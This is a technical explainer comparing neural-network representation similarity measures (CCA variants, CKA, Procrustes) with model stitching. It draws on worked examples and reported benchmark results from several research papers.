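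PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum found in X, and xⱼ is X's j-th column. The weight αᵢ is large if hᵢ accounts for much of the original activations. If two correlations are 0.9 and 0.1, their plain mean is 0.5, but PWCCA is 0.74 if the first has 80% of the weight. The weights come from only one of the layers, so swapping the layers can change the score.

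With this index, Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on correct labels were more similar to each other in their later layers than networks that had memorised random labels. Wider networks were also more similar to each other than narrower ones.

### Centered kernel alignment

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) object to any similarity index whose score stays the same when an invertible linear map is applied to a layer's features. They prove that such an index can't distinguish between two layers with the same number of features if that number is at least the number of images and, in each layer, no image's features are a weighted sum of the other images' features. Under those conditions, some invertible matrix turns one layer's features into the other's.

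AlexNet's Conv3, for example, has 64,896 features, but the ImageNet validation set has only 50,000 photographs, so CCA could give a trained and an untrained network a perfect score if each feature is a separate column. When Raghu and colleagues compare the same layer in two networks, they avoid this by treating each image position as a separate example. But they point out that positions in different layers don't naturally correspond.

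Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of a network's activations is informative. Gradient descent is sensitive to it, and the directions with the most variance tend to be similar in separately trained networks. They therefore want an index that doesn't change when the features are rotated, reflected, reordered or all multiplied by the same constant, but does change when some directions are stretched more than others.

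Centered kernel alignment (CKA) meets these requirements by comparing images instead of features. For each network, it measures how similar every pair of images is, using the dot product of their centred features. These values form the n-by-n matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is treated as one long vector. In its linear form, this equals

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F),

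where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two networks agree perfectly on which images are alike, up to a constant factor, and 0 if no feature in one correlates with any feature in the other.

Suppose network A's centred features for four photographs are a₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1) and a₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1). Network B swaps and doubles them, so its CKA with A is 1. Network C computes 10a₁ and a₂. When C is compared with A, the entries of YᵀX are 40, 4 and two zeros, so the numerator of CKA is 1,616. The denominator is about 5.66 × 400.02, which makes CKA about 0.71. CCA still gives A and C a score of 1, and an affine stitch could convert either network's features into the other's without error.

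CCA and CKA are symmetric, so neither can show that one network covers another but not the reverse. For example, network A covers network C, which computes only a₁ − a₂, but C doesn't cover A. The pair scores 1 on CCA and 0.71 on CKA in either order.

### Which index finds the corresponding layer?

Kornblith and colleagues tested the indices on ten small convolutional networks with the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer in one network, they found the layer in another network with the highest similarity score. A match was correct if both layers were at the same depth. They left out the final layer of class scores, so random guessing among the nine remaining layers would be correct about 11% of the time.

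They also included linear regression, which predicts X's columns from Y's by least squares and uses the share of variance explained as the score. Csiszárik and colleagues note that direct matching can serve as a similarity index in this way.

| Index | Unchanged by any invertible linear map? | Unchanged by rotation or reordering? | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | Yes | Yes | 1.4% |
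| CCA, mean squared correlation | Yes | Yes | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | Only if it keeps the same directions | Yes | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | Only if it keeps the same directions | Yes | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | No | No | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | For Y only | Yes | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | No | Yes | 99.3% |

All the indices in the table ignore uniform rescaling. PWCCA is sensitive to rotation because its weights depend on the individual columns of X.

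The CCA-based indices did little better than guessing, and changing SVCCA's 99% threshold didn't help. CKA was almost always right. A version of CKA that measures the similarity of two images as a function of the distance between them did equally well with suitable settings.

Balogh and Jelasity later repeated the test on ten ResNet-18 networks and got similar results, with 96% for linear CKA and 12.5% for PWCCA. Direct matching, scored by its numerical error, reached 92.5%, much better than linear regression did in 2019. Their map used the same weights at every image position, which may have helped.

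CKA's advantage was much smaller on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Kornblith and colleagues compared ten translation models on 75,804 tokens (words or parts of words), and every index did much better than chance. When they used the activations right after each layer's main operation, PWCCA identified the corresponding layer 96.1% of the time and linear CKA 86.0%. Balogh and Jelasity tested small vision transformers, which apply the same design to images. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 35% of the time and PWCCA 8%.

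The test also assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar. This is reasonable for networks with the same design, but a high score shows only that an index ranks layers in the expected order, not that one network could use the other's features.

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Wang and colleagues about networks trained from different initializations. Wang and colleagues' method counts every channel equally, whereas CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Kornblith and colleagues found that the networks were similar mainly in those directions, which are far fewer than the features in a layer. The last layer before the classifier had about ten such directions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

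CKA results also matched stitching results on the effect of training data. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, had similar early layers but different later ones. They were much less similar to untrained networks.

### What each comparison costs

An index needs only activations, so a researcher can run the images through each network once and then compare any pair of layers without using labels, gradients or the layers that follow them. Raghu and colleagues point out that SVCCA takes less computation than methods that train something new for each comparison, such as those of Lenc and Vedaldi and of Li and colleagues. They could therefore compare every layer throughout training with every layer of the finished network, and they found that layers near the input generally settle first.

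Training a stitch on the task requires labels, the top network's later layers, and a separate training run for each pair of layers in each direction. The 2019 test compared all nine layers across ten networks, which gives 45 pairs of networks and 3,645 pairs of layers. Stitching them in both directions would take 7,290 training runs. Direct matching still requires fitting a map for every pair.

Retraining takes the most computation of these methods, because it trains most of a network again. Yosinski and colleagues needed about 9.5 days on one graphics processor to train each network, so they had few results for each depth.

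CKA became a standard tool. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) calls it particularly simple and widely used, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists it among the most widely used measures for comparing networks.

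## Why was stitching taken up again in 2021?

By 2021, similarity indices had given conflicting results about whether separately trained networks learn the same features. That June, Bansal and colleagues at Harvard University returned to stitching as a better way to test this. Csiszárik and colleagues independently revived the method at about the same time.

Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, each training run produces its own features, incompatible with those of any other run. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same features, and better networks learn better versions of them. If the Anna Karenina scenario is right, swapping the early layers of two good networks should reduce their performance only a little, even if they were trained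 very differently. The early layers of a better network should also improve a worse one. A symmetric index can't test this last prediction, because it doesn't show which network is better.

### The stitching penalty

Lenc and Vedaldi reported the error that a stitched network reached after training. Bansal and colleagues define the quantity that this training tries to reach. Take a top network ψ′ ∘ φ′, where φ′ stands for the layers before the cut, and a candidate representation φ to replace them. Let S be a family of simple maps and L a loss, such as the error on test images. The stitching loss is the lowest loss that any map in the family can achieve:

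L_S(φ) = inf L(ψ′ ∘ E ∘ φ), over all maps E in S.

The symbol "inf" (infimum) means the lowest value, or the value that the losses approach if no single map attains it. The stitching penalty is the difference from the intact top network:

penalty = L_S(φ) − L(ψ′ ∘ φ′).

If the top network has an error of 5% and the best stitched network has an error of 7%, the penalty is 2 points. If the stitched network's error is 4%, the penalty is −1 point, so the top network's later layers perform better with the new features than with the original ones.

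Bansal and colleagues get the sign wrong when they describe the new representation as at least as good as the old one if the penalty is "non-negative". By their own definition, the penalty must be zero or below. The mistake remains in the version published at the NeurIPS conference, but they use the sign correctly elsewhere, as when they report a negative penalty for features learned from more data. A later formal treatment, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026), is consistent with the corrected reading. It proves that a positive gap in loss measures the information about the label that the top network's own features provide and the stitched features don't. It counts a negative gap as zero, since nothing is missing.

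When S includes the map that leaves features unchanged, a network stitched to itself must have a penalty of zero or less. Lenc and Vedaldi still measured penalties of up to 3.4 points for such networks, because training doesn't always find the best map. Bansal and colleagues also approximate the lowest penalty by gradient descent, fitting the map on training images and measuring the penalty on test images, so a measured penalty can be higher than the true one.

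### The stitching layer and its training

For convolutional networks, the stitching layer is a set of 1-by-1 filters between two batch normalisations. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds a constant, so the three steps together are one affine map. Where the layers being joined have 512 channels each, the filters have 262,144 weights, compared with about 11 million in all of ResNet-18.

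Bansal and colleagues train this layer with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Most of their experiments use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and they split these networks only between residual blocks. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, the stitching layer is a 768-by-768 matrix that acts on each patch separately.

They chose 1-by-1 filters so that the stitch could be folded into a neighbouring layer, giving the stitched network the same architecture as the originals. This works for a plain chain of convolutions but usually not for a ResNet, because most residual connections have no weights to absorb the stitch. The stitched ResNet therefore has one small extra layer.

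### Between plugging in and fine-tuning

Bansal and colleagues call stitching a "happy middle" between two simpler tests. One is to plug the bottom network's features straight into the top network. This fails even if the networks differ only in the order of their channels, and Lenc and Vedaldi had already found errors of over 99% without a learned map.

The other is fine-tuning, which also trains the layers above the cut. So many weights can then change that the network may perform well whatever features it receives. To demonstrate this, Bansal and colleagues froze the early layers of an untrained ResNet-164, a much deeper relative of ResNet-18, and trained the layers above them from fresh random weights. Strictly speaking, this is retraining from scratch, as in Yosinski and colleagues' experiments, rather than fine-tuning. Retraining could fail to distinguish the untrained early layers from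 trained ones, whereas stitching showed a difference. Yosinski and colleagues had found near-chance accuracy when they trained the layers above three or more untrained ones, but they used an older architecture and the harder ImageNet task.

A linear probe is a third alternative. It discards the top network and trains a linear classifier on the features of one layer. Probes work badly for early layers, whose features need further processing before a linear classifier can separate the classes. An early layer of an excellent network will generally score lower than a late layer of a mediocre one, so the score mostly reflects depth. Stitching avoids this by using the top network's remaining layers to process the features further. It also tests whether the features are compatible with another network.

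After a ResNet's final block, a stitch can do about as well as a new linear classifier. A low penalty there shows that the bottom network's features are good for the task, but it gives almost no evidence that they resemble the top network's.

### Do useless features matter?

Bansal and colleagues give four reasons to prefer stitching to indices such as CKA. The first is that an index compares all of a layer's features, including those that later layers don't use. In their thought experiment, adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation makes it no worse but lowers its CKA with the original.

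Suppose the original representation has 100 uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1, and the noise features also have a variance of 1 and are independent of everything else. The formula for linear CKA gives the same result with covariance matrices in place of YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY, because the constant factor between them cancels. The covariance between the old and new features is a 100-by-100 identity matrix followed by 1,000 columns of zeros, so the numerator is 100. The covariance matrices of the two representations are identity matrices of size 100 and 1,100, with norms √100 and √1,100. CKA is therefore

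100 / (√100 × √1,100) = √(100/1,100) ≈ 0.30.

A stitch can give every noise feature a weight of zero and copy the other 100, at no cost in accuracy.

The size of the effect depends on the variance of the noise. If each noise feature had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, CKA would stay above 0.999, but a single noise feature with a variance of 1,000 would lower it to 0.01. This happens because Kornblith and colleagues deliberately gave more weight to high-variance directions, so the objection applies when a high-variance direction is of little use.

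Later work supports the objection. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero for two networks that compute the same function and whose features can be mapped onto each other exactly. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) show in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that changing one image's features can be enough to bring CKA close to zero. They take two identical copies of a layer's features and, in one copy, move a single image's features further and further in some direction. If movement in that direction has no effect on the next layer, the network's output doesn't change. But CKA can still fall. With 10,000 images, features that vary about equally in 100 directions, and an image whose original features were of typical size, their formula gives a CKA that approaches about 0.001 as the distance grows.

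Something similar happens in real networks. Davari and colleagues cite a finding that a few dominant images produce the high CKA scores among the later layers of very large networks. They also trained networks to have much higher or lower CKA scores, with little effect on the networks' behavior.

Stitching ignores features that the top network doesn't need for its predictions, so two representations can be interchangeable for one set of labels and not for another. Almudévar and Ortega tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They kept the trained networks fixed and stitched them once for the 100 classes and once for the 20 groups. Apart from rare exceptions, which they attribute to imperfect training, pairs of layers were at least as similar on the easier task of predicting the 20 groups. In their framework, the most demanding task is to reconstruct the image,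 and representations that are interchangeable for that task are interchangeable for any labels that the image determines.

Bansal and colleagues accept this dependence but argue that networks learn similar features for many natural tasks. They trained a ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-10 images into two groups, animals and objects, and stitched its early layers into a network trained on all ten classes. The first half of the two-class network's layers worked about as well as the ten-class network's own. The same was true of networks trained with 10% or 50% of the labels replaced at random, but not of one trained on entirely random labels. These results suggest that early features depend little on the labels used in training. The penalty still depends on the top network's task, which these experiments did not vary.

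### Can a comparison be one-way?

Bansal and colleagues list asymmetry as the second advantage of stitching. The stitching penalty can be low in one direction and high in the other, whereas CKA is the same in both.

Almudévar and Ortega stitched 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained networks, each in both directions. The two directions gave about the same result for many pairs, but widely different results for many others. Almudévar and Ortega recommend reporting the worse of the two results as the measure of similarity, because a successful stitch in one direction shows only that the first representation contains the information the second provides for the task.

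But some indices are asymmetric too. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that linear regression gives different scores depending on which network's features it predicts. They consider this a defect because they want a true distance, which must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality (if A and B are both close to C, they can't be far from each other), so that standard methods can sort thousands of networks into clusters.

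But regression doesn't measure which features are better for a task. In the earlier example, network A has features a₁ and a₂, and network C has the single feature a₁ − a₂. If a₁ and a₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, A's features explain all the variance of C's, while C's explain only half the variance of A's. C's feature is still as good as A's two for recognising cats, and a stitch works perfectly in both directions. So the second argument is right about CKA, and regression only partly answers it.

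### What does a score of 0.8 mean?

The third argument is that a stitching penalty is easier to interpret than a CKA score because it has the units of the loss. A CKA of 0.9 indicates more similarity than a CKA of 0.8, but it's hard to say how much more or whether the difference matters. A penalty of 3 points on CIFAR-10 means that replacing the top network's early layers lowers accuracy by at most 3 points, and possibly less with a better-trained stitch.

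Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA does have a concrete interpretation. Give each image a random target number, and write the targets as a vector z. For a network with centred features X, find the linear readout that best matches the targets, with a penalty on the squared size of its weights. The solution has weights proportional to Xᵀz, so its outputs are proportional to XXᵀz. A second network with features Y gives outputs proportional to YYᵀz. The agreement between the two sets of outputs is their dot product,

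zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz.

If the targets are uncorrelated across images and have equal variance, the average of this product over many random draws of z is proportional to ‖YᵀX‖²_F, the numerator of linear CKA. Pairing each network with itself gives two more averages, and dividing by the square root of their product gives CKA exactly. CKA is therefore the normalised average agreement between two networks' linear readouts over random tasks. Almudévar and Ortega found another interpretation in experiments on fully connected networks, where CKA closely tracked how well one layer's features could be reconstructed from the other's by rotation and uniform scaling (R² = 0.937).

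The complaint that CKA has no meaning is therefore too strong, but few people care about predicting random targets. A network that recognises animals has to give similar outputs for two pictures of cats, while random targets for those pictures are unrelated. The stitching penalty is easier to connect to a practical question.

The same penalty can be large or small relative to the top network's error. A penalty of 3 points raises the number of mistakes by 60% if that error is 5%, but by only 7% if it is 43%. The penalty also doesn't show whether two networks with the same error fail on the same images, so *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* replaces accuracy with a measure of how closely the stitched network's predictions agree with the top network's on each image.

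### Which differences should a comparison ignore?

The fourth argument is that linear CKA may ignore the wrong changes to the features. Every comparison treats some changes as harmless, and linear CKA ignores rotations, reflections and reorderings. If each feature at each position is a separate column, shuffling the positions in a layer's feature grid in the same way for every image only reorders the columns, so CKA between the original and the shuffled layer is 1. But the shuffle destroys the spatial pattern that the next convolutional filters need. Removing useless coordinates is harmless, yet it changes CKA.

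With stitching, the researcher decides which changes count as harmless by choosing the family of maps. If the family consists of all reorderings of the channels, reordering the bottom network's channels can't affect the penalty, because the stitch can undo it. A 1-by-1 stitch can undo any invertible mixing of channels, but it can't move features between positions, so shuffling the positions can raise the penalty. Whether it does also depends on the layers after the stitch. A ResNet averages over all positions after its last block, so a shuffle at that point has no effect on the output.

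Williams and colleagues show that an index can offer the same choice. To compute their distances, they find the best alignment between two sets of features within a permitted group of transformations, such as reorderings or rotations, and measure the remaining difference. One version, for convolutional layers, permits rotations among channels and shifts of the whole grid. On a simple test set, it distinguished shuffled images from intact ones while treating shifted copies as equivalent. The fourth argument therefore applies to the use of CKA on flattened convolutional features, not to indices in general. Almudévar and Ortega avoided the problem by comparing CKA with reconstruction only in fully connected networks.

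### Could the stitch be doing the work?

A sufficiently powerful stitching layer could learn the task by itself and make any two networks look alike. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by using a network with random weights as the bottom network. The penalty was low at early cuts but high at late cuts, so the stitch can't build good late features out of arbitrary ones.

They take the low early penalty to mean that the early layers of a trained network really do behave much like random ones, and they note that CKA also rates the two as similar there. Hernandez and colleagues found the same pattern with small ResNets, but they suggest that after only a few random layers, the stitch can easily undo what those layers did and supply something usable. Either way, a low penalty at an early cut is weak evidence that two networks have *learned* the same features, since an untrained network also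 gets one. The penalty needs to be compared with that of an untrained network at the same cut.

Hernandez and colleagues also tried the reverse, stitching a trained bottom network to an untrained top network. Accuracy was sometimes high at the latest cuts. By that depth the trained features already separate the classes, and the stitch only has to adapt them to the few remaining random layers.

Bansal and colleagues also tried stitching filters of 1-by-1, 3-by-3, 5-by-5, 7-by-7 and 9-by-9. The largest have 81 times as many weights as the smallest, but size made little difference to the test error. This is some reassurance about the 2015 experiments, whose filter size is uncertain. However, the two networks were ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights, and they already stitched well with 1-by-1 filters, so larger filters had little to improve. Repeating the test with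 an untrained bottom network would have shown more directly whether larger filters start to learn the task.

### Where stitching and CKA disagree

CKA and stitching differ most clearly when they compare a network trained with labels to one trained without them. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, uses unlabelled images to train a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture and different features to copies of different pictures. A linear classifier is then trained on those features to predict labels. Bansal and colleagues compared a SimCLR ResNet-18 with an ordinary supervised one on CIFAR-10. CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, and was lower than between two supervised networks with different starting weights. The stitching penalty was at most 3 points, about the same as between two supervised networks, and stitching worked in both directions.

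On ImageNet, they stitched ResNet-50s trained by three self-supervised methods, SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, into a supervised ResNet-50. According to the paper's abstract, such stitches work without a drop in performance, but its summary table lists an error of up to 5 points for self-supervised networks. The cuts in the middle of the network provide the best evidence, because an untrained network also does well at the earliest cuts, and success at the last cut mostly confirms what was already known, that a linear classifier works well on self-supervised features.

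Bansal and colleagues also trained pairs of networks in the same way from different random starts, and found that each pair could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points. This held for ResNet-18s of three widths, ResNet-164, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, and when the two networks learned from separate sets of images. The researchers call this property "stitching connectivity" and conjecture that almost all networks trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same kind of data have it.

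"Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations" varied the resources used in training to test whether better networks learn better versions of the same features. ResNet-18s were trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the early layers of each were stitched into the network trained on 10,000. That network's error fell when it received features learned from 25,000 images. Extra training of the stitch probably doesn't explain the improvement, because features learned from 10,000 images also went through a stitch. The number of images made little difference at the first few cuts but a large difference in the middle of the network.

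Networks of different widths gave a similar result. Features from a network with more channels per layer improved a narrower one, but features from the narrower network didn't improve the wider one. Replacing features from an earlier stage of training with those from a later stage also gave a similar result.

| Networks compared | CKA | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, different random start | Varies, sometimes 0 | Penalty up to 3 points |
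| SimCLR and supervised, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to 0.9 | Penalty up to 3 points |
| 5,000 and 25,000 training images | As low as 0 | More images give better features |
| Quarter width and double width | 0.7 to 0.9 | Wider networks give better features |
| 80 and 160 passes through the training data | Similar | Longer training gives better features |

*Understanding the Inner-Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown et al., 2024) reports the same pattern in language models, where features learned with more data or greater width can improve a weaker model.

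The results on data and width are the best argument for stitching, because a symmetric index can't produce findings of this kind. The results also weren't guaranteed, since a network trained on more images might have learned features that were better for its own later layers but useless to the later layers of a weaker network.

The disagreement over self-supervised networks is harder to judge. Bansal and colleagues favour stitching partly because its results fit the intuition that successful networks learn similar features. But the experiment was meant to test that intuition, so agreement with it can't show that stitching is the more accurate method. The low penalty shows that the supervised network's later layers can use SimCLR's features after an affine correction. The low CKA means that the two networks differ in which pairs of images they represent as alike. Both can be true, and Bansal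 and colleagues reconcile them by concluding that the features differ only in directions that don't matter for classification. They also softened their general claim, from calling stitching a "much better suited tool" than the indices for studying representations in June to writing in the conference version that it "can be" better suited "in various scenarios".

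## Do similarity indices predict whether a stitched network will work?

Bansal and colleagues had found pairs of networks with low CKA that could still be stitched together. In October 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues studied the relation between similarity indices and stitching more closely by measuring how the indices change as a stitched network gets better or worse.

They distinguish two meanings of similarity. Representational similarity is a statistical or geometric relation between two sets of features, which an index such as CKA computes from the activations alone. Two representations are functionally similar if network B can do its task with network A's features, which also depends on the layers that use those features. An index could be a good guide to functional similarity, but its formula doesn't guarantee this because it leaves out the later layers.

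### Fitting the stitch

Csiszárik and colleagues joined networks of the same design at the same layer, using a 1-by-1 stitch. For direct matching, they collected the bottom network's features in a table A and the top network's in a table B, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. They then looked for the matrix M that minimises ‖AM − B‖_F, the square root of the summed squared errors. They solved this problem for three kinds of map:

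- **Any linear map.** The solution is M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, a substitute for the inverse that works for tables that aren't square. Adding a column of ones to A supplies the constant, which makes the map affine.
- **Orthogonal maps**, which can only rotate and reflect the features. A singular value decomposition writes AᵀB as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S only stretches. The best orthogonal map is UVᵀ, which leaves out the stretching.
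- **Maps of rank k**, which pass everything through k numbers at each position. The solution takes the predictions of the unrestricted map and keeps only the k directions in which they vary most.

For task-loss matching, they started from the unrestricted least-squares solution and trained it for 30 epochs. The loss compared the hybrid's class probabilities with those of the intact top network. Training on the correct labels instead did not change their main findings.

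The stitch's initial weights mattered more. They trained 100 stitches between copies of a small network, starting 50 from random weights and 50 from the least-squares solution. Some of the random starts got stuck at poor solutions, while the least-squares starts did consistently well. Lenc and Vedaldi had used random weights in 2018, so some of their failed stitches might have worked with a better start.

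### Results on three architectures

The experiments used three convolutional networks. Tiny-10, a plain ten-layer network, and ResNet-20 classify CIFAR-10 images, with average accuracies of 86.55% and 91.95%. Inception V1 predicts 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces in the CelebA dataset. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs that differed in random starting weights and the order of training images, and averaged ten runs. They report relative accuracy, the stitched network's accuracy divided by that of the intact top network.

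Task-loss matching brought ResNet-20 almost back to full accuracy at most layers. It did worst after the first convolution, where relative accuracy was still 80%. It also worked throughout Tiny-10, though less completely. Direct matching did significantly worse and made accuracy collapse at several layers, but it worked fairly well in the middle of ResNet-20 and at almost every layer of Tiny-10. At later layers, orthogonal maps did as well as unrestricted linear ones. Making ResNet-20 two, three or four times as wide improved the stitches further.

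The loss of accuracy at the first convolution doesn't fit the idea that early layers are the easiest to exchange. The loss may come from how the stitch was trained rather than from a real difference between the networks.

Relative accuracy on CelebA can make stitching look more successful than it was, because most of the attributes are imbalanced and always guessing the more common answer already gives 87.63%. Between two CelebA networks, relative accuracy was at least 99.8% with task-loss matching and 98.7% with direct matching. The high baseline matters most for a second experiment, in which the bottom network was trained on ImageNet instead of CelebA. At the last cut, task-loss matching reached 97.02%, about three quarters of the way from guessing to the intact network. The lowest result for direct matching, 93.45%, is slightly less than halfway.

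They also tried to improve direct matching by weighting some errors more heavily. Weighting by gradients, which estimate how strongly each feature affects the output, did not consistently help. Giving more weight to large activations helped Tiny-10 significantly, so errors in large activations seem to do more damage than errors in small ones.

### Indices during training

In the main test of the indices, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched two Tiny-10 networks at the third layer and trained the stitch on the task. As it trained, they compared its output with the top network's own features, using four indices:

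| Index | What happened as the stitched network improved |
|---|---|
| Linear regression fit | Fell |
| CKA | Fell, with large differences between runs |
| CCA | Could not change |
| SVCCA | Jumped up and down, with no overall relation to performance |

Two of these results follow from the set-up. The stitch started from the least-squares solution, which has the best possible regression fit, so training could only make the fit worse. Applying an invertible linear map does not change CCA, and a stitch is normally such a map. The fall in CKA is more informative, and it agrees with Lenc and Vedaldi's 2015 finding that the closest reconstruction need not give the best accuracy.

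Csiszárik and colleagues next lowered CKA on purpose. They stitched a ResNet to itself, starting from the map that copies every channel, so CKA was 1 and accuracy was unchanged. They then trained the stitch for two epochs with a loss that rewarded accuracy and penalised CKA. CKA fell below 0.7, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. For comparison, the average CKA after ordinary stitching between separately trained networks was 0.92 for ResNets and 0.88 for Tiny-10.

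The earlier two-feature network shows how this can happen. It outputs "cat" whenever a₁ exceeds a₂ by more than 1.5. Suppose a stitch replaces the features with 2a₁ + a₂ and a₁ + 2a₂. The difference between them is still a₁ − a₂, so the output is the same for every picture. The features (3, 1), for example, become (7, 5). But the stitch has tripled the variation in a₁ + a₂, which the network ignores. If a₁ and a₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, CKA between the old and new features is

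10 / (√2 × √82) ≈ 0.78.

A stitched network can also fail when CKA is high. Swapping a₁ and a₂ leaves CKA at 1, but the network gives the wrong answer for the photograph with features (3, 1). For this reason, Csiszárik and colleagues note that maximising CKA is not a way to find a stitch. Any rotation of a good solution has the same CKA, and most rotations produce features that the later layers can't use.

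So the value of an index at the join doesn't determine how well the stitched network performs. Indices may still help researchers choose which networks or layers to stitch. These experiments compared a stitch's output with the features it replaced, whereas researchers normally use CKA to compare the original features of two networks. That value is fixed before anyone trains a stitch, and it could still be related to the final accuracy. Training a stitch to have low CKA also shows only that low CKA and high accuracy can occur together, not that they often do.

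### Low-rank and sparse stitches

Linear CKA and SVCCA both treat variance as a guide to importance. Csiszárik and colleagues tested this assumption on Tiny-10 by limiting the stitch to rank 4, 8 or 16.

At the same rank, task-loss matching clearly outperformed least squares. The least-squares map uses its few directions to explain as much variance as possible, while the task-trained map uses them to improve classification. If these directions were the same, the two maps would have performed about equally well. Some of the gap is expected, because only the task-trained map was trained for the measured quantity. But least-squares matching with no rank limit had worked fairly well on this network, so the choice of directions probably matters.

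They also tested how many channels a stitch needs to combine. They used an L1 penalty to push most of the matrix's entries towards zero, then set the smallest ones to exactly zero. With direct matching, accuracy dropped sharply once 80 to 90% of the entries were zero, while task-loss matching still found a useful map. Even so, accuracy declined as the maps became sparser, so the relation between two networks is usually more than a reordering of channels.

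More than one map can work at a given layer. Csiszárik and colleagues averaged the matrices of two successful Tiny-10 stitches, and the result also worked at most layers. It did not work at the first three, where the two stitches were apparently separate solutions. This is another reason not to expect one index value to correspond to success.

### Testing the indices against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, had already proposed judging the indices by how networks behave. A good index should be sensitive to changes that affect behaviour and unaffected by changes that don't. They measured behaviour by training a linear probe on a layer's features or by testing the whole network on unusual inputs, and did not stitch any networks.

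Besides CKA and PWCCA, they tested the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is what remains after the best rotation of one set of features onto the other:

d(X, Y) = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. They first centred both sets of features and scaled them to the same total size.

Their first tests used copies of BERT, a language model, trained from different random starts. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network, so the random start affected the measured distance more than large differences in depth did. CKA did better on this test but failed a second one, in which they deleted a layer's principal components (its independent directions of variation), starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once the altered layer's distance from the original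 exceeded the usual distance between two training runs.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None deleted | – | 80% |
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

This probing task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Deleting the directions therefore removed more than half of the layer's advantage over guessing, and CKA did not detect the loss. These directions had little variance, but the probe's accuracy depended on them.

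Ding and colleagues then turned these tests into a benchmark. From a collection of representations, they took the one with the best behaviour score as a reference. For every other representation, they computed its distance from the reference and the difference in behaviour, and they calculated the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that the distance puts the representations in exactly the right order. These are some of the results:

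| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's random start and layer | Probe accuracy, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT's random start and deleted components | Probe accuracy, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed for fine-tuning BERT | Accuracy on sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds for all of BERT's training | Accuracy on sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
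| ResNet-14's random start and layer | Probe accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14's random start | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The indices carry some information about behaviour. They rank BERT's layers well, but they barely predict how well separately trained networks will perform on unusual inputs. Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes because it was never far behind the best index.

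That recommendation has not held up well. Balogh and Jelasity ran similar tests with linear probes on ResNet-18 and small vision transformers, using three image datasets. They varied either the layer and random start or the number of deleted components, which gave 12 tests. They added direct matching, scored by both the numerical error of the map and the accuracy of the stitched network.

| Measure | Lowest rank correlation | Highest rank correlation |
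|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | Not significant | 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| CKA | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Direct matching, numerical error | Not significant | 0.98 |
| Direct matching, stitched accuracy | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The last two rows use the same maps, so the more reliable results in the last row come from running the top network's later layers on the mapped features. Some of this advantage arises because the probe and the stitched network are both scored on classification, while an index is computed without the labels.

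The ranking of the indices also depends on the kind of damage. PWCCA did better than CKA in Ding and colleagues' deletion test. But in another study, described in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, researchers deleted individual units from convolutional networks and found that CKA and Procrustes tracked the change in behaviour better than the CCA-based indices did.

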